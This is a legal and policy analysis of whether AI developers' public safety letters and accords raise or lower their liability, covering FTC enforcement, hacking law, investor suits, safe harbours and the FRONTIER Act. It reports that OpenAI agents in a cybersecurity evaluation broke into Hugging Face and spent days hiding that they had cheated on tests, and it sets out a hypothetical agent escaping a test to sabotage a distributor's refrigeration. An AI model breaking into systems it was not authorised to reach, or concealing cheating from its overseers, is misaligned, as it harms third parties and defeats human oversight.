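Critics of safety letters assume that a developer who signs one will bear less of the cost or blame when its model does harm. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the charge more bluntly on 30 September 2026, when he chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. LaCasse quotes him in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* as saying that when AI executives admit their product is out of control, their next words are "But we're not responsible for it."

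A developer cannot end its liability to third parties by announcing that it is not responsible, and what it says about a danger can become evidence against it. Signing a letter therefore tends to raise a developer's exposure slightly, though what the developer does afterwards usually affects its exposure more.

The size of these effects is uncertain because courts have decided few cases about AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the Senate hearing that negligence, product liability and deceptive-practice law may all apply to AI agents. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Ohm expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a clear statute.

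### Public warnings as evidence

In a negligence case, the injured party generally has to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen that kind of harm. A public warning helps prove this. Courts usually admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, and often admit employees' statements about their work. The notice on the *Pacing the Frontier* website that comments do not necessarily represent any company's views would weaken such evidence but might not keep it out. Amodei's September essay would be harder to dismiss because he runs the company and gave a mechanism, a timeframe and a sum.

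But since the summer of 2026, a lawyer has hardly needed a letter to show that an attack by AI agents is foreseeable, because every developer now knows that one can happen. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that roughly 700 of the about 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the tests.

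A company's internal records are also likely to be stronger evidence than its public letters. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the attack on the day the Accord was signed. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. If LASST can prove that from OpenAI's logs, the fact that the company's executives signed a statement about extinction will add little to its case.

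Warnings could matter more for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. In California, a plaintiff can seek them for especially bad conduct that showed a conscious disregard for other people's safety, but needs clear and convincing evidence. If an executive publicly predicts a type of attack and then refuses to pay for a cheap safeguard against it, the prediction makes it much easier to prove that the disregard was conscious. The plaintiff still has to prove the refusal, so a public warning adds little risk for a developer that took reasonable care.

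A warning can also raise the legal exposure of developers who did not sign it. A court could treat Amodei's essay as evidence of what any competent developer should have known by September 2026. Rivals cannot avoid this exposure by staying silent, so it is a weaker reason for silence than it first appears.

A warning can help its author in one way. Makers often have to tell users about a product's dangers, and a business that ignores clear instructions may bear part of the blame for an accident. But a statement about human extinction gives users little instruction, and the owner of a computer system hacked by an AI agent never bought the agent or agreed to run the risk.

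### Promises that create a duty

A person who voluntarily takes on a safety task can acquire a legal duty to do it carefully. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US injury law that judges often follow, covers someone who undertakes a service for another party and should recognise that a third person's safety or property depends on it. A typical example is an engineer who agrees to inspect a factory's boiler for its owner.

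If the engineer inspects the boiler carelessly and it explodes, an injured neighbour may be able to sue the engineer as well as the factory. The neighbour has to show that the careless inspection increased the danger, that the engineer had taken over a duty the factory owed its neighbours, or that the harm occurred because the factory or the neighbour relied on the inspection. This rule applies only to physical harm, including property damage.

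A developer's safety letter fits this rule poorly. The developer usually makes its promise to the public at large rather than undertaking a service for another party. If it promises an audit and never starts one, the danger is no greater than if it had promised nothing. Few owners of hacked systems will have read the letter, so few can have relied on it. Much of the harm agents are likely to do, such as exposing data or interrupting a business, is also not physical.

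A developer that runs an agent probably already owes a duty of care to the people the agent could foreseeably hurt, even if it has made no promise. The assumed-duty rule matters most for people who would otherwise owe the victim no duty, and outside evaluators are in that position far more often than developers.

The promise is more useful to a plaintiff as evidence of what reasonable care looks like. A developer that has publicly called outside audits essential will struggle to convince a jury that a careful company could do without them. It can still argue that it promised more than the law requires, and judges are often receptive because they do not want to punish companies for setting themselves high standards. A broken promise therefore helps prove negligence but is seldom enough by itself.

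### Broken promises as deception

The most direct legal risk from a broken promise comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a claim was misleading in a way that mattered to customers. It doesn't have to show that anyone was injured or that the company meant to deceive.

Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency can enforce commitments like those in the Accord. That is right in principle, and it partly makes up for the lack of any enforcement mechanism in the White House's announcement. But a case based on the Accord's text alone would be difficult, because the signers wrote that companies "should" set up controls, which is not quite a claim that they have done so. The FTC would also have to show that customers cared about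 the commitments. It would have a much easier case against a company whose sales page falsely claimed that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards.

A company can also withdraw a promise. If it does so openly before changing its conduct, the FTC will find it hard to argue that the company misled customers about what it was doing. The legal risk falls mainly on a developer that breaks a promise while still taking credit for it.

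The penalty for a first offence may be small. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its main route into federal court to recover money for consumers. A first case often ends instead in an order on how the company must behave, with fines if the company breaks it. In 2011 Facebook accepted such an order to settle FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

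For a safety letter, this process could matter more than a fine. If a developer broke a promise it had made voluntarily, the FTC could turn that promise into an order that the developer must obey for years.

Only the FTC can bring a case under the FTC Act, but states have similar laws. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws on 14 October, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The case tests whether courts will hold a developer responsible for its own statements about safety. However, statements to users are closer to advertising than to a letter signed with the president, and a case about child safety differs in many ways from one about rogue agents.

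### The FTC investigation

Signing the Accord did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from the FTC. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating both companies, among others, and *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called this the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. The signing did not prompt the investigation either, since the FTC had opened it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) put the start before OpenAI's model went rogue.

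On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. It asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Investigators can use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. A safety letter could easily become part of that comparison, although the FTC is not reported to have asked for any.

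The FTC went further on 26 October and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before possible litigation, and they do not mean it has found a violation.

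In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if those tests lead to hacks, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Zweifel-Keegan adds that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He believes that talking about agents as though they were people is an attempt to shield the companies behind them.

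Two years earlier, Ferguson, then a commissioner, had dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool for what other people might do with it. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the FTC had cancelled its order against Rytr.

The two positions can be reconciled, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas a developer that tests its own agent gives the instructions itself. Ferguson's objection in the Rytr case also doesn't apply to a broken safety promise, because the developer made the statement and the FTC doesn't have to guess what a customer might do. A chair who is wary of speculative harms may therefore be more comfortable bringing a case over a false promise than on many other grounds.

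Ferguson also co-chairs the task force that Trump set up after the Accord, so he is well placed to learn which companies fall behind on it. But a regulator who helps oversee a voluntary scheme may be reluctant to discredit it with a lawsuit. He has shown little deference to the developers so far. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questions the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking an exemption from antitrust law.

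### Gaps in hacking law

If a person had broken into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors could clearly have used the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. Lawyers disagree about how the Act applies when nobody at the company wanted the break-in. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent may have no malicious intent and may only be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by lawyers at another firm, raises the same question about OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents.

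Ohm's testimony focused on this gap. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he saw a place for criminal law but warned that prosecutors may struggle to prove intent under a standard written for human perpetrators. He was more confident about civil cases, because judges can adapt old principles such as negligence to new situations.

Safety letters do little to close the gap in federal law, because a developer that warns about rogue agents shows that it knew an attack was possible, not that it intended one.

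California's computer crime law may be easier to use because it covers anyone who "knowingly" causes unauthorised access. LASST's suit against OpenAI, which OpenAI calls "completely without merit", relies on this law and on another state law in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that under the newer law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A company's earlier warnings could help show what it knew, though a general warning is weak proof that it knew about a particular attack.

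LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not asking for damages, so a win would restrict OpenAI's conduct but would not compensate victims.

Ohm urged Congress to go further and impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested letting consumers sue over cyberattacks by agents. Strict liability would make safety letters less important in court. Because care would be irrelevant, a clean audit would not help the developer's defense, and victims would not need to prove that the developer had foreseen the danger, except perhaps when seeking punitive damages.

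### What developers tell investors

A developer that sells shares to the public has to be more careful about its safety claims. If its prospectus (the document describing the company to investors) contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The directors can also be personally liable, unless they show that they investigated properly. So claiming that outside evaluators work inside the company is riskier in a prospectus than in a chief executive's essay, where the risk is modest.

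The same document can reduce exposure if it warns investors clearly enough. Anthropic's prospectus does this at some length. Curi reports that, besides warning of legal claims that agents might bring, the company expected disproportionate government scrutiny and said that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. An investor who buys the shares anyway will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told of these risks.

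These warnings protect the company only against claims by investors. If an Anthropic agent damages someone's computers, that person may have bought no shares and accepted no risk, and could even quote the prospectus to show that the company foresaw the damage. The warnings can therefore increase the company's exposure to people who aren't investors.

The protection is also incomplete. Congress created a safe harbour that shields companies from liability for predictions that come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Companies can still be sued for describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for allegedly keeping quiet about a flaw in its Google+ network that exposed users' private data, while its filings discussed such problems only as risks. A developer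 that warns investors that its agents might break into outside systems should therefore say so if they already have.

Suits by investors are an indirect way to make AI safer. The company compensates people who lost money on its shares, while the victims of an accident get nothing from the suit. But these suits do encourage accuracy, since a finance director who has to defend every safety claim in a prospectus will probably ask engineers whether it is true.

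### Shared standards and audits

Joint accords offer signers a better chance of lowering their exposure than the other letters do. Courts often consider industry practice when they decide whether a defendant was careful. If the signers of the Accord agree on a set of controls, a signer that follows them can tell a jury that it did what the world's leading companies consider sensible.

A court can reject this defence if the whole industry has been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal case, two tugs were towing coal barges that sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though few tug owners supplied receivers. He wrote that "courts must in the end say what is required" because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

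Under *The T.J. Hooper*, developers can't make a practice reasonable just by all adopting it, which limits what they can gain by agreeing on a weak standard. But most juries will find it hard to second-guess the engineers of six leading companies, and a plaintiff would need an expert to name the precaution they should have taken. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand could point to radios, which were cheap and had helped other tug captains reach shelter. There may be no such obvious equipment for keeping an AI agent under control.

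A shared standard can increase legal exposure even for developers who never signed it. A victim suing one of them could ask why it had no outside auditor when its main competitors had agreed that every developer should hire one.

A clean audit report is similarly good evidence of care in a negligence case, as long as the auditor was competent and independent and examined the part that failed. It helps the developer less in a product liability case, where care is often no defence. If the report found a fault and the developer released the model without fixing it, the report could be the most damaging document in the case.

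Companies know this, and some try to keep such reports confidential by having their lawyers commission them. This doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a large data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission it. The tactic may do more harm to AI safety than the rulings do, because a report that only lawyers are free to circulate is less likely to reach the engineers who could use it.

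### Vague wording and requests to government

The easiest way for a developer to limit its exposure is to promise nothing definite. Courts tend to dismiss a company's general praise of its own product on the grounds that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. A plaintiff would find it very difficult to sue over the promise in the Dumfries House Principles to act with prudence.

Statements of opinion also get some protection. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a company's statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The speaker may still be liable if the opinion is misleading because it leaves out important facts, such as that the speaker made no real inquiry first. The Accord's line about each company's responsibility for its own technology is an opinion of this kind and does not claim that any model is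 safe.

If a safety letter includes a date, a named auditor and a description of the test, outsiders can check the promise, but lawyers can also use it against the developer. A cautious legal department is therefore likely to remove those details.

Under a doctrine that the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, companies do not break antitrust law by jointly asking the government to act, even if they hope the action will hurt their competitors. A letter that requests government action, such as *Pacing the Frontier*, is therefore fairly safe under antitrust law. The doctrine would not cover a private agreement among the same companies to slow down while they waited for an answer. It also does not stop a court from admitting the letter as evidence of what the signers knew.

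### Can an evaluator be liable?

An FTC official said on 30 September that the agency would also seek information and testimony from METR as part of its investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI had used METR to investigate their security incidents, so this may only mean that METR holds useful evidence. As a nonprofit, METR would be harder for the FTC to sue, because the agency's powers mostly cover organisations run for the profit of their owners or members.

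Section 324A fits a victim's negligence suit against an evaluator better than one against a developer, because an evaluator performs a service for another party and clearly should know that other people's safety depends on it. Suppose an evaluator agrees to check whether an agent can escape from a test, carelessly reports that it cannot, and the developer removes a safeguard because of the report. If the agent then escapes and destroys equipment, the owner has a plausible case that the developer's reliance on the evaluator led to the harm.

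The case is weaker if the developer would have run the same test anyway, or if the evaluator had agreed only to measure abilities, not to approve anything. It is also weaker when the loss is purely financial. Courts have long worried that people who write reports could owe unlimited sums to strangers. Partly for this reason, New York's highest court refused in *Ultramares* (1931) to let a lender sue a company's auditors for ordinary negligence, though the lender could still sue for fraud. Other states have been somewhat more generous to people who relied on an auditor's report, but a stranger whose business an AI agent interrupts may never have heard of the evaluator.

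Making evaluators liable could help developers. Suppose an agent does $100 million of damage and a jury puts 20% of the blame on an evaluator that has only $5 million. Some states let victims collect the full sum from the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would pay $80 million instead of the $100 million it would have owed without an evaluator. The evaluator would pay $5 million, and the victims would be left $15 million short.

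Evaluators can protect themselves by asking the developer to cover their legal costs and any damages. If the developer agrees, most of the liability moves back to it. Outsiders may therefore learn more about who would pay for an accident from the contract between the two than from anything either has published.

### A promised audit that never happens

In a hypothetical case that brings these rules together, a developer promises in a public letter that an outside auditor will check its controls before each major cybersecurity test, but never hires one. During a test, one of its agents escapes, breaks into the computers of a drug distributor and turns off the refrigeration. Medicines worth $10 million spoil, and the distributor loses another $30 million of business while it is closed.

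| Claim | If the developer had promised nothing | If it promised audits and skipped them |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Available | Stronger, because the developer itself had treated audits as a sensible precaution |
| Assumed duty of care | Not available | Available in theory but weak, since the distributor never relied on the promise |
| Product liability | Unlikely, as the agent was in an internal test and not on sale | The same |
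| California hacking law | Possible, if the developer acted "knowingly" | Slightly stronger, if the letter shows what it knew |
| Punitive damages | Possible, but hard to win | More likely, especially if staff had warned that the test was unsafe |
| Deception (FTC or a state) | Needs some other misleading claim | Available, even if nobody had been hurt |
| Investor lawsuit | Needs some other misleading claim | Available if the company repeated the promise to investors and its shares fell when the truth came out |

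The distributor's main claim is negligence in both cases. To benefit from the broken promise, it has to persuade the court that an audit would probably have found the fault, which is hard to prove when nobody carried one out. The claims that exist only because of the promise mostly belong to others, such as the FTC and investors. So the promise adds more to what the developer might lose than to what the victim might receive.

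To see how this could affect the developer's decision, suppose the accident has a 5% chance of happening and, if it does, the distributor has a 50% chance of winning $40 million. If the developer breaks its promise, the distributor's chance of winning rises to 60%, and there is a 10% chance of an FTC case that would cost the developer $5 million in legal fees and compliance work. An audit costs $800,000, cuts the chance of an accident to 2.5%, and gives the developer enough evidence of care to lower the distributor's chance of winning to 40%.

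| What the developer does | Expected damages | Expected cost of an FTC case | Cost of the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises nothing, skips the audit | $1.0 million | None | None | $1.0 million |
| Promises nothing, has the audit | $0.4 million | None | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Promises the audit, skips it | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | None | $1.7 million |
| Promises the audit, has it | $0.4 million | None | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |

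The audit costs less than the $1 million in expected harm it prevents, so it is worth doing. A developer that has promised nothing and cares only about money will still skip it to save $200,000. If the developer has promised the audit, skipping it would cost $500,000 more than doing it, so it hires the auditor. In this example, the promise reduces the risk because breaking it would be expensive.

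But the developer's cheapest course is never to make the promise. On these numbers, the law gives a developer a reason to keep a specific commitment once it has made one, but also a reason not to make one unless customers, recruits or politicians would reward it with benefits worth more than $200,000. The reason to keep the promise depends heavily on the FTC. If the developer expected no case from the agency, keeping the promise and breaking it would each cost $1.2 million, so its legal exposure would not favor either choice.

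## Promises offered for legal protection or in place of legislation

A developer that signs a safety letter gets little legal protection in return, because courts still apply the same liability rules to it. Legislators can change those rules, for example by lowering what a developer owes after an accident in exchange for the audits and controls that companies now promise voluntarily. That shift in liability would be visible in the text of the statute, whereas a letter's effect on a jury is mostly guesswork.

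Four legal devices come up in the debate over AI letters, and they protect companies from quite different things.

| Device | Who gains protection | What they must do for it | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | A company, or its auditor, that meets stated conditions | Meet the conditions | Victims who could otherwise have sued |
| Federal preemption | Companies that state laws would otherwise bind | Obey the federal rule, if there is one | States, and residents whom their laws protected |
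| Approval that displaces product liability | The maker of an approved product | Pass a regulator's review | People harmed by an approved product |
| Antitrust waiver | Competitors that coordinate | Stay within the terms of the waiver | Customers, who may pay more or wait longer |

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. US copyright law has one for websites that host other people's uploads. If a user uploads a pirated film, the site generally owes no damages as long as it didn't know about the film and takes it down promptly after a complaint. In exchange, film studios get a quick way to remove copies.

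A safe harbour for AI developers could make people safer or less safe, depending on its conditions. In the earlier hypothetical, a model's expected harm is $1 billion, of which its developer can expect to pay $250 million. If the precaution that lowers the chance of harm from 1% to 0.4% now cost $200 million, the developer would skip it under ordinary liability, because it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $150 million. If taking the precaution removed all liability, the developer would take it, because doing so would save the full $250 million.

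| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected cost | Expected harm | Share of the harm that others bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Skips the precaution | $250 million | $1 billion | $750 million |
| Safe harbour for taking the precaution | Takes it | $200 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Safe harbour for publishing a document that costs $1 million | Publishes it and skips the precaution | $1 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |

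The demanding safe harbour leaves everyone other than the developer $350 million better off, even though it relieves the developer of all liability, while the lax one leaves them $250 million worse off. A clause that protects developers therefore does not by itself show that a bill is bad for safety.

Members of Congress have proposed a safe harbour for evaluators in the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require the biggest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

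The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would bar lawsuits against a licensed verifier for ordinary carelessness over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident in which a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, for example through a cyberattack without human oversight. Victims could sue only if the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove the misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. If an AI agent destroyed a power station and nobody was hurt, the station's owner could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied.

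There is good reason to give verifiers some protection, because few organisations could afford to check a frontier model if one mistake might cost them billions. A nonprofit such as METR certainly couldn't. The bill also encourages care by requiring verifiers to have a licence and a senior member of staff to certify that each report is accurate and that the verifier has no conflict of interest. But a verifier that follows the formal rules and does mediocre work would still face little legal risk after a catastrophe.

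This immunity could indirectly protect developers too. In some of the states where each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, a jury may assign a share to someone who is immune from suit. The developer would then pay less, and the victims would bear the verifier's share.

### Preemption and the FRONTIER Act

The US Constitution lets Congress override state law, a power called preemption. Developers gain from preemption because they no longer have to satisfy different rules in each state. Congress could replace strict state laws with an equally strict federal law, a weaker one or nothing.

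In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labour groups also opposed it. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

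The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same project, but its preemption clause is narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary also names laws that states have already passed as the clause's targets, namely California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so a company could still sue a developer for negligence if an AI agent wrecked its computers.

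In exchange for a single national rule, developers would take on federal duties that grow with their size.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; have an outside audit every year |
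| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

Developers that broke these rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that only just qualifies as large spends about $900,000 a day on AI development, so the fine for one continuing violation could exceed that spending. A company that only just qualifies as very large spends about $9 million a day. The richest developers spend many times as much and might find the maximum fine for one violation tolerable.

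An order to stop would worry developers more. If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and a developer that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

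These provisions would also give developers some protection. Federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under them, and the Secretary would have to justify a provisional order at a hearing if the developer requested a hearing. The bill would also shift some political responsibility to the Secretary, whom the public would blame for an order that came too late.

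OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including its audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had not previously backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. OpenAI would benefit from preemption of state rules, but if that were all it wanted, it would have little reason to endorse the audits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the House sent it to two committees in July.

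### Approval and product liability

Under an approval regime, a company needs a regulator's permission before selling a product. Sacks objected in September that developers wanted such a process to override product liability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Amodei asks for something close to approval. He wants qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. But none of the five elements he lists would limit anyone's right to sue.

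Regulatory approval does not shield a company from liability unless legislators or courts decide that it should. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the federal approval process for high-risk medical devices barred most state-law claims by a patient injured when a catheter burst. A year later it let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue the drug's maker, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the warning label. The medical device statute contained an express preemption clause, which the drug statute lacked.

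The wording that grants legal protection can be very short. Under federal law, a carmaker that complies with a safety standard is not exempt from liability at common law (the rules judges developed for injuries). The House Transportation Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* would strike the words "does not exempt" and make compliance protect the carmaker from that liability. One of its stated purposes is to stop lawsuits from supplanting the regulator's standards.

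Amodei compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and in all three industries people can often still sue a maker whose product met federal standards. If Congress followed his comparison closely, developers would face both a regulator's review and lawsuits. If it instead copied the rule for medical devices, victims of an approved model could get no compensation when the regulator had missed a fault. That is a serious risk with AI, because people can find new uses for a model within weeks of its release and testers cannot try them all.

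Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the essay would prompt accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Established companies do bear the fixed cost of compliance more easily. But an agency that could block models could also block Anthropic's, and the company has a lot to lose from that because it has one of the most capable models on the market.

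### Antitrust and the proposed standards body

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers agreed to limit the size of their training runs, they would risk a government case and private lawsuits, in which customers can collect three times what they lost. A waiver would remove that risk. A careful one might cover only safety limits, expire after a few years and require an official to attend the companies' meetings. Without terms like these, the companies could use the meetings to discuss prices. Constantin quotes Sacks accusing them of wanting to "form a cartel".

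A waiver would not take any claim away from the victim of an AI accident. It would mainly burden customers, who might have to wait for better models or pay more for existing ones. It could also reduce risk quite directly by letting rivals agree to take a costly precaution together, as in the earlier example, when such an agreement might otherwise break the law. But a waiver only permits an agreement, and the companies would still have to settle on its terms.

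Companies probably need less antitrust protection to agree on how to test models than on how fast to build them. Since 2004, an organisation that develops technical standards has been able to limit any antitrust damages to the actual loss by notifying the government. Participating companies don't get this protection, but courts usually look favourably on standards with a real safety purpose.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a standards body in September. It would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which cites CNN. The talks began after Demis Hassabis proposed the idea in a July essay, so they were not a response to the political pressure that followed Amodei's essay.

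Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and this power comes mainly from federal law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA's rules. An AI standards body that companies could leave whenever they disliked a result would have little in common with FINRA.

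Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can spot faults but can't by themselves change how companies behave. Among other things, she wants companies to have a duty to fix what testers find, and testers to have a way to tell outsiders about failures. Elon Musk suggested that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them, but they might exaggerate what they found or agree to go easy on each other.

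### Laws that hold developers to their word

Statutes can also make promises harder to break. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Ignoring the framework would be an offence even if the government could not show that anyone had been hurt or misled.

In the earlier example of the promised audit, the developer's cheapest option was to promise nothing. A duty to publish a framework removes that option. A developer might respond with a framework too vague to violate, so the bill directs a new official at the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements.

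The bill would also close several gaps in the Accord. Large developers would have to publish a summary of each annual audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. For very large developers, the verifier would judge whether the safety measures were adequate, whereas the Accord's auditor judges only whether they work as the company intended.

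The test of adequacy is loose, however. A developer passes if its precautions are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure several major diseases could use this test to justify a large risk of catastrophe.

Some developers have supported binding rules of this type. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025 and SB 315 in early 2026. He describes them as transparency laws, and at the time he wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. OpenAI has also backed state legislation, according to CBS News. This support counts against the claim that all developers only want protection. It is fairly weak evidence that they would make sacrifices, because disclosure requires little extra from a company that already publishes its safety policies. Anthropic's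 later request for a government power to block models is stronger evidence, since that power could stop the company from releasing a model.

From 9 December 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, Constantin reports. An injured person must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the maker presented it. A developer's promise that its models are "safe by design" may therefore help a claimant.

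The European rules compensate individuals, not companies, and cover only products that reach the market after 9 December. They would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's rogue agents attacked it, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them.

### Did the Accord hold back legislation?

On the day the executives signed the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, explains that any senator can block such a request by objecting. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

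Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes provisions in the bill that have no counterpart in the Accord. A new AI Safety Board would have set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

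The timing suggests that the pledge did not kill the bill. Cruz had been working on a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Early that morning, before the White House meeting, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. On 11 September, a day before Amodei's essay appeared, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had already described the trouble. The House was also slow. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

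Cruz's stated reasons also had little to do with the Accord. He said that Warner's bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that federal standards must deal with the "patchwork of state laws". He also described AI as a race with China. For two years, he had favoured preempting state AI laws. One objection was enough to block the bill, so it would almost certainly have failed that day even if the executives had stayed away.

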